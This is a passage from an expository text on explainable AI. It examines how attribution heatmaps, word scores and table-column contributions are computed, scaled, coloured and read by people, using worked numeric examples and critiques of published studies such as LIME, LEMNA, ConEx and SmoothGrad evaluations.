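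Spagnolo, Molchanova and colleagues (2024) kept the channels separate for this reason in *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation*. Their network marks brain lesions using two types of MRI scan, FLAIR and MPRAGE. They trained and tested it on about 4,000 scans from 687 patients. For each lesion, they computed one map per scan type with a variant of SmoothGrad that explains only that lesion's voxels (three-dimensional pixels). They compared averaging with taking the maximum as ways to combine the maps for a lesion's individual voxels, but not as ways to combine the two scan types.

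For correctly detected lesions, the FLAIR map was positive inside the lesion and negative around it, while the MPRAGE map showed the reverse. With values between −0.1 and 0.1 removed, the median was 0.50 for positive FLAIR gradients and −0.20 for negative MPRAGE gradients. Spagnolo and colleagues conclude that FLAIR contributed more. This agrees with clinical experience, since only some of these lesions are clearly visible on scans like MPRAGE.

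The signs are opposite because lesions are bright on FLAIR and dark on MPRAGE, and a negative gradient means that a darker voxel would make the model more confident of a lesion. Both scans were evidence of a lesion, but adding typical values of 0.5 for FLAIR and −0.2 for MPRAGE would give 0.3, as if MPRAGE were evidence against one. Taking the maximum absolute value would give 0.5 and leave out MPRAGE.

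Multiplying each gradient by how far the voxel differs from healthy tissue would fix the signs. If a lesion is one unit brighter than healthy tissue on FLAIR and one unit darker on MPRAGE, the contributions are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and −0.2 × −1 = 0.2. They add up to 0.7 without cancelling, but readers can't tell from the total that most of it came from FLAIR.

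## Heatmaps laid over images

Once channel reduction has left one number per pixel, plotting software scales the numbers, blanks out some of them, enlarges the array if it is smaller than the photograph, assigns colours and blends the result with the picture. These steps come after the attribution method has run, so two people can run the same method on the same model and publish pictures that give different impressions.

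### Scaling

A colour scale covers a fixed range, such as 0 to 1, so the software first divides every attribution by some number. An obvious choice is the largest attribution in the same image. The strongest pixel in every image then gets the darkest colour, whether its attribution was 10 or 0.25.

Tětková and colleagues compare this with three alternatives in their study of networks that detect defects in barley kernels. Each method uses either the maximum or the 99th percentile, the value that 99 per cent of pixels fall below, taken from either one explanation or a whole set. Suppose a strong map has a maximum of 10 and a 99th percentile of 2, while a weak map has a maximum of 0.25 and a 99th percentile of 0.2. The 99th percentile of the two maps together is 1.6. The table shows how dark two pixels become, from 0 for white to 1 for the full colour.

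| Divisor | Pixel with 1.0 in the strong map | Pixel with 0.1 in the weak map |
|---|---|---|
| Each map's own maximum | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Maximum of both maps | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Each map's own 99th percentile | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 99th percentile of both maps | 0.63 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the weaker pixel looks four times as strong as a pixel whose attribution is ten times larger, because a single outlier of 10 pushes the rest of the strong map towards white. Tětková and colleagues recommend one divisor for the whole set, and prefer the percentile because outliers affect it less. They illustrate the differences with four pictures of one kernel and did not test them on readers. A shared divisor is clearly right for comparing images, but it can leave a weak map almost blank. Readers who want to see the pattern within one image may therefore still prefer the map's own percentile.

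Sharing a divisor doesn't help with maps from different methods, whose values lie on different scales. To average such maps, Tětková and colleagues first convert each to the same bell-shaped distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, keeping the pixels' ranking by value. This discards the magnitudes and makes about half the pixels negative, even in a map that had only positive values. The average map beat a randomly chosen method on many of their measures, but it ranked ninth and seventh out of 14 overall for the two defects they studied.

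### Clean-up, colours and blending

Dividing by a percentile leaves a few values above 1, which the software clips to 1. In the strong map, pixels with values of 2 and 10 then have the same colour. Thresholding instead blanks out everything below a cutoff. If the cutoff keeps the top 5 per cent of pixels, every heatmap highlights the same share of its image, even if the model relied on the whole scene.

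Smoothing replaces each value with an average of its neighbourhood. If each pixel takes the average of itself and the pixels on either side, the row 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 becomes 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, and the heatmap highlights two pixels that had no attribution. Neighbouring positive and negative values also cancel, unless the software removes the minus signs first.

Some heatmaps are coarser than the image and have to be enlarged to cover it. If a method such as Grad-CAM returns a 7 by 7 grid for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. Software usually blends the values between cell centres, which produces soft blobs. If the edge of a blob seems to follow a dog's back, this may be a coincidence, because the original grid had no detail finer than 32 pixels.

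A one-directional colour scale, such as white to red, suits values that can't be negative. Values that can be positive or negative need a two-directional scale, such as blue to white to red, with white fixed at zero. If attributions run from −1 to 3 and the software stretches the scale over that range, white falls at 1, and a pixel with +0.5 turns pale blue, the colour for evidence against the output. Setting the ends to −3 and 3 prevents this. Tětková and colleagues use red for −1, white for 0 and green for 1, but people with the most common kinds of colour blindness confuse red and green.

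Rainbow scales run from blue through green and yellow to red. Their brightness rises and then falls, so darker does not consistently mean stronger or weaker. Abrupt changes of hue look like boundaries even where the attributions change gradually. The scales also give the lowest values a vivid blue, which tints the parts of the photograph that did not affect the model's decision.

To lay the heatmap over the photograph, software mixes the two:

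displayed colour = α × heatmap colour + (1 − α) × photograph colour

When the heatmap is half transparent (α = 0.5), pure red turns pink over white snow and dark red over black fur, although the attribution is the same. So readers can't reliably judge values from an overlay. Placing the heatmap beside the photograph avoids this but makes it harder to match locations between the two.

### Pixels, superpixels and coarse regions

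Some methods give one attribution to each superpixel, a group of neighbouring pixels. This makes the heatmap easier to read but requires choosing how to divide the image. Tětková and colleagues explain one kernel with LIME under two segmentations and get visibly different heatmaps from the same model. For their main tests, they used an algorithm that groups nearby pixels of similar colour, set it to split the kernel into several pieces, and treated the background as one segment.

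Colouring each superpixel by its total attribution also exaggerates the large ones. Suppose a superpixel of 1,000 pixels has an attribution of 2 and one of 100 pixels has an attribution of 1. The larger one contributed twice as much, but it is twice as dark over ten times the area, so it gets twenty times as much colour. Dividing each attribution by the superpixel's area makes the total colour proportional to the attribution, but then the smaller superpixel is five times as dark although it contributed half as much.

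A method's test results also depend on whether it scores pixels or segments. Tětková and colleagues used two tests that replace the most important parts of the image with its average colour and measure how far the model's confidence falls. LIME and SHAP, which score segments, did best when the test replaced whole segments. Methods that score single pixels did better when the test replaced pixels one at a time. The design of the tests partly explains this, because the pixel test has to order the pixels within a segment randomly, and the segment test has to average the pixel methods' values. Ranking methods by only one of these tests would be misleading.

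How well people perform also varies with the unit. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of heatmaps and similar highlighting. In one, radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with fine-grained maps than with coarse ones, but only if they were more experienced. In another, people had to name a photograph's class after seeing only the highlighted part. They did better with regions from XRAI, which scores segments, when a single object defined the class, and better with Grad-CAM's broad areas when the class was a complex scene.

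An expert's marking of the image may be an unreliable way to decide which unit is best. In the barley study, one annotator outlined the parts of each kernel that showed a defect. For kernels that had lost some of their husk, replacing those parts reduced the model's confidence by a score of 0.50, on a scale where higher means a larger drop. For kernels with pink fusarium, a fungal infection, the score was only 0.18, although both networks were about 96 per cent accurate. Tětková and colleagues suggest that infected kernels may have other diseases and look generally unhealthy, so the network could use signs outside the pink patches. If so, a heatmap that matched the expert's outline would be plausible but unfaithful.

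### Brain scans with a known answer

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, designed prediction tasks in which they knew where the information was, so they did not need expert markings. They did this because two heatmap methods had contradicted each other. They had trained a network to estimate age from brain scans and compared its heatmaps for people with multiple sclerosis and healthy people. LRP gave the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled spaces, more weight in the patients, while SmoothGrad gave them less.

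The study used MRI scans of 45,760 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A network that predicts the volume of the hippocampus might rely on the ventricles instead, because the sizes of different brain regions are correlated. Siegel and colleagues therefore condensed the measurements of other regions into a set of components that capture their shared variation, used these to estimate the target region's measurement, and kept only the difference between the real and estimated values. The network had to predict this difference from unaltered scans.

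They checked the procedure by training networks on scans with the target region blanked out. For nine of ten measurements, the share of variation that the network could predict fell to 4 per cent or less. The exception was brain stem volume, where it fell from 77 to 31 per cent. In further tasks, networks predicted "artificial diseases" defined by two regions at once, and the total amount of white-matter lesions. For the lesion task, the correct heatmap was the outline of each person's lesions. For age there was no exactly correct heatmap, so they compared the heatmaps with 17 anatomical signs of ageing from earlier research.

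Before scoring, they took absolute values, smoothed each map over about 4 millimetres, scaled it to its 99th percentile and applied a cutoff. Grad-CAM often failed to rank the target among the three most highlighted regions, even when the task depended on a single region. LRP highlighted large areas outside the target. SmoothGrad consistently found the right regions, although its raw maps are noisy and need this processing. The ranking roughly reversed on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images: LRP and Grad-CAM scored well, and SmoothGrad scored worse.

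Siegel and colleagues conclude that LRP and Grad-CAM are tuned to photographs, with their sharp edges and distinct objects. The reversal is good evidence that a method's performance on photographs does not predict its performance on brain scans. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because most of the brain tasks also involved predicting a quantity instead of a class, and the networks worked in three dimensions. Siegel and colleagues suspect that LRP rules that discard negative evidence may suit object recognition but distort explanations of predicted quantities. Input × Gradient, which they describe as the most basic form of LRP, performed well.

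The argument that everything highlighted outside the target region must be wrong also has a gap. Suppose two people each have a hippocampus of 4.0 cubic centimetres, but the volume expected from the rest of the brain is 4.2 for one and 3.8 for the other. The network should return −0.2 for the first and +0.2 for the second, and it can distinguish them only by using the rest of the brain. Blanking out the hippocampus shows that the other regions are useless on their own, but not that the network ignores them when the hippocampus is visible. Some of LRP's false positives may therefore be faithful. Grad-CAM's misses are still errors, because the network certainly needed the target region.

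### Where, but not what

Even a correct heatmap shows only where in an image the model found something relevant to its decision. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that estimates age from faces. The network placed three people in the age groups 3 to 7, 25 to 32, and 60 and over, and all three heatmaps highlight the eyes. Closer analysis suggests that the network had detected large irises in the first face, more visible eyebrows and whites of the eyes in the second, and wrinkles in the third.

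A heatmap also doesn't show how a model combines pixels. Suppose two pixels both have the value 1, and the baseline is 0. One model multiplies them and another averages them. Both models return 1, and Shapley values give each pixel 0.5 in both cases, so the heatmaps are identical. But setting one pixel to 0 reduces the first model's output to 0 and the second's only to 0.5.

Coloring a pixel red for positive attribution also doesn't show whether it counted because it was bright or because it was dark, the difference between the FLAIR and MPRAGE scans in the previous section.

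Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *CHiQPM*, add that heatmaps generally don't show how certain the model is. They propose a network that describes each bird species by a few shared features and can return several species when it can't narrow the answer to one. The network uses the bronzed cowbird's red eye to distinguish it from the similar shiny cowbird. In one photograph the eye is pale and the eye feature hardly responds, so the network returns a group of black bird species that includes the right one. An ordinary heatmap can't show that this evidence is missing.

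In *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models*, Dong and Crisan (2025) made heatmaps for models that give text answers to questions about charts. They got a different map for every layer of the model and every token of the question, and found that there isn't always a single map that represents the whole process.

### Splitting a heatmap by concept

One response is to make a separate heatmap for each concept, meaning a pattern that the network detects internally, such as fur or a red spot. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, describe how these maps relate to the ordinary one. They treat the network as two steps, from pixels x to concepts h and from concepts to the output y. Attribution then also takes two steps, backwards:

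1. Divide the output y among the concepts, which gives each concept k a contribution Rₖ.
2. Divide each Rₖ among the pixels, which gives Rₚₖ, the joint contribution of pixel p and concept k.

If neither step loses or adds anything, all the joint contributions together add up to y. Under some further assumptions about the model and the attribution method, a stronger result holds for every single pixel:

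Rₚ = Rₚ₁ + Rₚ₂ + … + Rₚ_K

Here K is the number of concepts and Rₚ is the pixel's value in the ordinary heatmap. For example, if two pixels x₁ and x₂ both have the value 1 and a network computes h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₂ and y = 2h₁ − h₂, the output is 3. The contributions relative to a baseline of 0 are as follows.

| | Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Ordinary heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
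| Pixel 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Pixel 2 supports the output as strongly as pixel 1 through the first concept but counts against it through the second, so it looks half as important in an ordinary heatmap. Such a heatmap combines each pixel's values across concepts, just as it combines them across colour channels, and positive and negative values can cancel in both cases.

Finding the concepts is harder than adding them up. Achtibat and colleagues treat each channel in a hidden layer as one concept. They run LRP backwards through that channel alone and collect the images in which it contributed most, so that people can work out what it detects. For a photograph of a northern flicker, a kind of woodpecker, the ordinary heatmap highlights the head, especially the black eye and a red stripe. The heatmaps for single channels also show that some channels respond to the dots on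 the bird's body, and this dotted texture is the most relevant feature for the prediction. Their "concept atlas" labels each superpixel with the concept that matters most there.

However, a single channel may respond to several unrelated things. Chormai and colleagues therefore look for concepts among combinations of channels. They insert an extra layer that rotates the activations into new directions and then back again, which leaves the output unchanged. With LRP, the contribution of concept k is

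Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

where a is the list of activations, c describes how the output responds to small changes in each of them, and Uₖ selects the directions that belong to the concept. A search then looks for directions that contribute strongly to the output. For a basketball photograph and VGG-16, it produced four heatmaps, which the authors interpret as the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball.

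Because the rotation preserves lengths and angles, the contributions Rₖ add up to a · c for every choice of directions, including random ones. A split that adds up to the ordinary heatmap is therefore not necessarily correct. Showing that "outfits" is a real unit in the network takes other evidence, such as what happens when someone removes it.

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) starts from words instead. A language model lists visual attributes of each class, such as "yellow beak" for a hornbill, and a segmentation model searches for them in the images. An attribute stays on the list if it appears in at least 15 per cent of the class's images and passes a test of how well the attributes cover the object. ConEx computes a direction for the attribute in the network's activations, and multiplies a map of where the attribute is present by an LRP map. It scales each presence map by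 the response to a typical example of the attribute, not by the map's own maximum, so faint responses stay faint and readers can compare images.

Because of the multiplication, these maps don't add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap. Elisha and colleagues instead test them by revealing pixels in order of importance and tracking the model's confidence. On ImageNet with the ResNet50 network, ConEx scored 59.1, compared with 58.0 for the best ordinary heatmap method they tried and 54.8 for Grad-CAM. They also credit the maps with leaving out spurious features, which is an advantage only if the model doesn't use them. If a classifier relied on a watermark in the corner, an attribute list built from descriptions of the object would probably omit it, and people hope heatmaps will expose this kind of error.

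### What people do with heatmaps

In Müller's review, 47 of the 68 studies compared showing people heatmaps with showing them no explanation. Of these, 26 found that heatmaps improved people's performance in at least one condition, 33 found no effect in at least one, and 14 found harm. Some studies fall into more than one group, so these figures don't give a success rate. At least six in ten of the 68 studies used laypeople, mostly recruited online, and only about half reported statistical tests.

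Results are mixed for forward simulation, in which people predict the classifier's output. Müller found two studies in which heatmaps didn't help, one in which they made performance worse, and none with consistent benefits. In three experiments by Colin and colleagues (2022), heatmaps helped people predict the output of a biased model and learn how a model distinguished two similar kinds of leaf, but didn't help when the model often confused two species of fox. Müller suggests that the heatmaps for right and wrong predictions looked almost the same, as would be expected if the model relied on the correct part of the image but misclassified it. Colin and colleagues also tested highlights computed from the image without the model. People predicted less well with these than with no highlights, so the benefit of the real heatmaps came from their content.

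Heatmaps help less when people have to classify the image themselves. They generally didn't improve the accuracy of laypeople naming everyday objects, doctors reading medical images or experts looking for mines in sonar images. In one medical study, they helped doctors when a disease was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. This is a form of over-reliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong. People who had to guess the ages of faces did equally well with real and deliberately distorted heatmaps, so they probably weren't using the information in them. The clearest exception is teaching, where people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better in a later test.

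*See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a heatmap's colour scale makes a difference. The researchers recruited 455 people online, showed each of them 16 images with heatmaps from LRP, Grad-CAM or LIME, and asked them to judge whether the model's prediction was correct. The three scales were BWR and Coolwarm, which both run from blue to red, and Cividis, which is designed for people with colour vision deficiency.

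Average accuracy was 51.4 per cent, close to guessing, and did not differ significantly between the scales. Participants nevertheless reported an average confidence of 73 per cent. The other scores suggest that they accepted about 70 per cent of the correct predictions and 67 per cent of the wrong ones. The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it can't show whether the heatmaps encouraged this.

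The 78 participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, were as accurate as the others but less confident, and they found the task harder. Labarta and colleagues report that these gaps were wider with Cividis than with BWR. That result needs checking, because the published figures give the same group sizes for each scale, yet the larger gaps are less statistically significant, when they should be more so.

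More informative pictures seem to help people understand a model, but they take longer to use. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes graphs that show several combinations of image patches, each sufficient for the model's decision, and what happens when some patches are missing. Participants understood the model better with these graphs but needed 70 per cent more time than with ordinary heatmaps. An earlier version of the graphs took even longer and brought no improvement.

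Müller also found that in all six studies that combined heatmaps with concepts, people did better than with heatmaps alone. Elisha and colleagues ran a narrower test, in which 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the matching concept from five candidates. They were right 72 per cent of the time with ConEx, compared with 58 and 34 per cent with two older concept methods; guessing would give 20 per cent. People can thus recognize ConEx's concepts fairly well, but the test did not require them to predict what the model would do.

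## Scores on words, code and table columns

Designers have more choice of unit for text, program code and tables than for a photograph, which is already divided into pixels. A sentence can be divided into letters, word parts, words or phrases, and a program into bytes, instructions or lines. In a table, the unit can be a column or a range of values within it, such as an income between 25 and 45 thousand.

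### From token vectors to word scores

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each one with an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers learned in training. Gradient-based methods return one attribution for each of these numbers. To colour a word, software must reduce these attributions to a single score, much as it does with the colour channels of a pixel.

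Suppose embeddings have only four numbers, and a method returns these attributions for three words of "The food was not good":

| Token | Attributions | Sum | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 1.5, −1.5, 1.2, −1.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| not | −1.5, 0.5, −1.2, 0.2 | −2.0 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| good | 0.5, −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.6 |

The sum and the mean both make "not" the strongest word and leave "was" blank. The L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) makes "was" the strongest and hides the opposite signs of "not" and "good".

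Researchers use both kinds of rule. *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) sums the values for LRP but takes the squared L2 norm for gradients. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show how far the results can differ for one decision by a film review classifier based on BERT, a widely used language model. The token "eastwood" had the highest score in the sentence under the L2 norm of the gradient, a middling score under Integrated Gradients, and the lowest under LIME and Gradient × Input. Gradient × Input multiplies each gradient by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products (the dot product).

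The L2 norm for gradients and the dot product for Gradient × Input have the theoretical advantage that neither depends on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for the embeddings. Unlike red, green and blue values, the individual numbers in an embedding usually mean nothing by themselves. An engineer could rotate all the embeddings and adjust the model's next step to compensate, and the model would give the same output for every text. The rotation would change the mean of the gradient, but not its L2 norm or its dot product with the embedding.

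The evidence doesn't fully support this. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) uses models that read two sentences in any of several languages and decide whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Zaman and Belinkov reasoned that faithful attributions should pick out corresponding words in a text and its translation. If the English text has "8pm" and the German has "20 Uhr", they add the scores of the two German words and compare the total with the English score. The table shows the average rank correlation between scores in English and in four other languages, where 1 means that the words have the same order of importance.

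| Method | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| Absolute gradient | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Layer activation | 0.56 | 0.70 |

The mean of Gradient × Input ranks words exactly as the dot product does, so 0.06 is a bad result for the rule that looks best in theory. But the last row casts doubt on the test. Layer activation measures how active the neurons in one layer are and doesn't depend on the model's answer, yet it scores 0.70, almost the highest. So a method can give consistent scores across translations without explaining the decision, perhaps because words like "the" get small values in every language. Consistency is a reasonable requirement, but it can't show which rule is the most faithful.

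Bastings and colleagues designed a stricter test, in which they knew the right answer. To some of the training texts they added shortcuts, invented tokens that determined the label. Models trained on the altered data classified at least 99.7 per cent of new texts with such tokens correctly, while models trained on the original texts got 50 per cent, no better than guessing. The first group must therefore have relied on the invented tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens highest. Some of the most popular configurations of the scoring methods did poorly even with simple shortcuts, and details such as the choice between the L1 norm (the sum of absolute values) and the dot product could make a significant difference.

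Scores for word parts then have to be combined into scores for words. *More Than Words* (2021), whose tokenizer splits "ailments" into "ai", "lm" and "ents", averages the three scores. If each part scores 0.2, the word scores 0.2 by averaging and 0.6 by summing. Summing preserves the total, which is useful for a method like the one in *DePass* (2025), whose raw scores add up exactly to the model's output. However, it favours long and rare words, because they have more parts. *DocXEval* (2026) sums the scores and then scales down the sums for larger groups in proportion to group size. If the smallest group is a single token, this is the same as averaging.

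Both rules hide differences between the scores of a word's parts. According to *DePass*, a high score on one part can indicate that this part triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

It may be better to treat words as units from the start. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared two ways of scoring spoken words. Scoring small pieces of a recording and then merging the scores into words produced explanations whose measured agreement never exceeded 0.6. Altering whole words gave much more reliable results. As with Shapley values for pixels, merging the scores of parts is not equivalent to scoring the whole.

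### Scoring a negation

Negation is hard to represent with word scores because the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a classifier ignores every word in a review except "good" and "not". It gives the review 2 points for "good" alone, −0.5 for "not" alone, and −1.5 for "not good".

A simple method is to replace one token at a time with padding, a filler token with no content, and measure the change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defines the score of token i as

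φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with token i replaced by padding)

where f is the model's score for the answer in question. For "not" this gives −1.5 − 2 = −3.5, and for "good" it gives −1.5 − (−0.5) = −1. Shapley values instead average over the two orders in which the words could be added. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes second, so its average is +0.5.

| Method | not | good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
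| Replace one word at a time | −3.5 | −1.0 | −4.5 |
| Shapley values | −2.0 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| "not good" as one unit | – | – | −1.5 |

A heatmap would therefore colour "good" as negative under one method and positive under the other. Both colours are accurate in a sense, because "good" lowers the score in this sentence, where "not good" is worse than "not" alone, but would raise it if "not" were absent. Readers can't tell from either pair of numbers that "not" reverses the meaning of "good". Scoring the phrase as a unit avoids the contradiction, but readers then can't see what each word did.

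*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also divides each set of scores by the sum of their absolute values. The first row becomes −0.78 and −0.22, and the second becomes −0.8 and +0.2. This makes methods with different scales easier to compare, but readers can no longer tell whether the evidence was weak or strong, as with heatmaps scaled to their own maximum.

### LIME step by step

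Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which separates the units of the explanation from the numbers the model uses. The model can work with embeddings while the explanation refers only to words. For a text, LIME works as follows:

1. Choose the units, such as words, and write the original text as a list of ones, with one entry per unit.
2. Make many copies in which a random selection of the ones becomes zeros. A zero means that the unit is absent.
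3. Turn each copy back into text, run the classifier on it and record the output f(z).
4. Give each copy the weight π = exp(−D²/σ²). D is its distance from the original, and σ determines how quickly the weight falls with distance.
5. Fit a linear formula g(z′) to the outputs, using at most K units. The fit minimizes the sum of π × (f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies. Since trying every combination of K units would take too long, LIME selects them with Lasso, a kind of regression that sets many weights to zero, and then fits their weights by least squares.
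6. Display the weights as bars, and highlight the same words in the text.

The negation example has only four possible copies: one with neither word (score 0), one with "not" (−0.5), one with "good" (2) and the original (−1.5). If all four have equal weight, the best linear formula has a constant of 0.75 and gives −2 to "not" and +0.5 to "good". It is off by 0.75 on every copy, because a linear formula can't represent "not" reversing the effect of "good".

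If σ is so small that the copy with neither word hardly counts, the two words' weights approach −3.5 and −1. So σ alone can determine whether "good" gets a positive or negative weight. The result matches the Shapley values when all copies count equally, and it matches the scores from replacing one word at a time when σ is small.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on readable classifiers that used at most ten words per review, so the researchers knew which words were correct. LIME found over 90 per cent of them on average. They also explained a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94 per cent of held-out messages, but LIME highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, 99 per cent of them in "Atheism". On web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy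 was only 57.3 per cent.

They then asked crowd workers without training in machine learning to delete words that seemed irrelevant. Retraining the classifier without those words improved its accuracy on the web pages. This is good evidence that word scores can help people find a fault that consists of particular words. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen units can't describe some behaviour. For example, if a classifier labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", no single superpixel is responsible.

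### Highlighted program code

*LEMNA* (Guo, Mu and colleagues, 2018) adapted this approach to computer security, where a unit may be a single byte. One classifier it explains finds where each function begins in a compiled program, a necessary step in reconstructing the program's instructions from its raw bytes. The classifier reads up to 200 bytes at a time, and LEMNA colours the most important ones by rank, from red through orange and gold to yellow.

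In one case the classifier correctly marks a byte with the value 83 as the start of a function, and LEMNA ranks the 90 just before it highest. The value 90 is an instruction that does nothing, which compilers often insert as padding before a function, so an analyst can see that the classifier learned a familiar rule. In another case LEMNA highlights "04" within an instruction that fetches a function's first argument. The byte is more informative here than the whole instruction, because a different number in that position would not suggest the start of a function.

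LEMNA changes the fifth step of LIME in two ways. It fits a mixture of several linear formulas instead of one, so that it can follow a curved boundary between the classifier's answers, and takes its explanation from the formula that fits best near the input. It also restricts how much the weights of neighbouring units can differ:

|β₂ − β₁| + |β₃ − β₂| + … + |β_M − β_{M−1}| ≤ S

Here βⱼ is the weight of unit j, M is the number of units, and S is a limit that the user sets. This constraint, called fused lasso, favours runs of neighbouring units with similar weights. Guo and colleagues say that in a product review it highlights the phrase "not worth the price", where other methods might highlight only "not".

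The constraint highlights words together, but it doesn't model how they interact. In the earlier example, forcing "not" and "good" to have equal weights gives each −0.75. The total of −1.5 looks right, but the formula now gives "good" alone a score of 0 instead of 2. Only the mixture of formulas could represent the reversal.

LEMNA's typical error in approximating the function classifiers' output was 0.01 to 0.02, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for LIME. This comparison favours LEMNA somewhat, because it measures the fit of the whole mixture, while an analyst sees the weights of only one formula. In a second test, which is more relevant to the highlights, Guo and colleagues blanked out the five bytes that LEMNA ranked highest. The classifiers then kept their original answer in at most 25 per cent of cases. They kept it considerably more often when LIME chose the bytes.

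The researchers also used the highlights to correct mistakes. For each error, they made extra training examples by replacing the misleading bytes with random values. After retraining, one classifier missed 59 function starts instead of 107 and marked 62 false ones instead of 129. However, the extra examples seem to have come from the same errors the researchers then counted, so the improvement on new programs may be smaller.

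### How people read highlighted words

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether readers understand importance scores as intended when the scores are shown as colours. Each of 50 crowd workers saw 150 review sentences with the words shaded in random intensities of red, and rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. No shade has a correct rating, but if people read only the colour, a word's length or meaning should not affect their ratings.

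Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings. Ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because a longer word has a larger coloured box, and then fell. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly reported what they themselves would have found important. One participant gave a red full stop only a 3 because it was unclear why a full stop would matter.

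A word's rating also depended on how its colour ranked within the sentence. I wouldn't necessarily call this a misreading, since software often scales the colours separately for each sentence, which makes them comparable only within that sentence.

A German version with 25 participants and a supposed fact-checking model confirmed the effects of word and sentence length. Capitalized words also got higher ratings. In a third study, Schuff and colleagues used real scores from Integrated Gradients and compared three displays. Bars separate from the text removed the effect of word length, presumably because every word had the same space for its bar. Adjusting the colours to offset the expected errors stopped ratings from drifting upwards over the session but distorted the effect of word length in a new way. Most of the other effects remained with both the bars and the adjusted colours.

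In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100 participants and sentences from Wikipedia. They found the word-length effect again and also looked for effects of adjacent words. With random colours, a darker word on the left made a moderately coloured word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, like "New York". A darker neighbour outside the phrase made the word seem less important.

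With real SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the word on the right instead. Neighbouring words fairly clearly matter, then, but the direction of the effect is unclear, and a designer couldn't yet correct for it with a fixed formula. Giving "New York" a single score and colour would at least remove the problem within that phrase.

### Table columns and reference applicants

Most table columns already have names that people understand, so the units seem obvious. The designer still has to decide what to compare each value with. For a linear formula such as the loan model, the contribution of a column is

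weight × (applicant's value − reference value)

The refused applicant has an income of 30 thousand and one missed payment. Compared with a reference applicant who earns 40, has no missed payments and scores 0.5, income contributes 0.05 × (30 − 40) = −0.5 and the missed payment contributes −0.8. Adding these to 0.5 gives the applicant's score of −0.8. Other references give other explanations of the same refusal:

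| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Missed payments | Applicant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 40, none missed | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Earns 60, none missed | 1.5 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Earns 20, three missed | −2.9 | +0.5 | +1.6 | −0.8 |

In the first row the missed payment matters more, and in the second row income does. In the third, both columns count in the applicant's favour, because the reference applicant was refused by a much wider margin. Those scores are correct, but they explain why the applicant did better than the reference applicant, not why the bank refused the loan. An explanation of the refusal should use a reference applicant the bank would approve.

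A bar chart shows each contribution as a bar from zero, extending left if negative and right if positive. The bars are usually sorted by size, and the chart often omits the reference score. A waterfall chart starts at the reference score, and each bar begins where the previous one ended. With the first reference, the income bar runs from 0.5 to 0 and the missed-payment bar from 0 to −0.8, so readers can see the reference score, the final score and the approval threshold together.

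The order of the bars can mislead readers, though. With the second reference, the chart starts at 1.5. If income comes first, the score falls to 0, which is still an approval, and the missed payment then takes it below the threshold. If the missed payment comes first, the score falls to 0.7, and income then takes it below the threshold. The bars have the same lengths in both orders, but a different column seems to cause the refusal in each.

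If a model's columns interact, their order can also change the lengths of the bars. The same happens with the words in "not good". Starting from 0, "not" gets −0.5 and "good" gets −1 if "not" comes first, but "good" gets +2 and "not" gets −3.5 if "good" comes first. Waterfall charts of Shapley values avoid this by averaging each contribution over all orders.

Correlated columns cause further difficulties. Suppose the bank's table also records monthly income, which is always a twelfth of annual income. One model could use only the annual figure, another only the monthly figure, and a third could give half the weight to each. All three would make the same decision about every real applicant, but with the first reference, annual income would get scores of −0.5, 0 and −0.25 respectively. A reader who saw the score of 0 might conclude that annual income doesn't matter.

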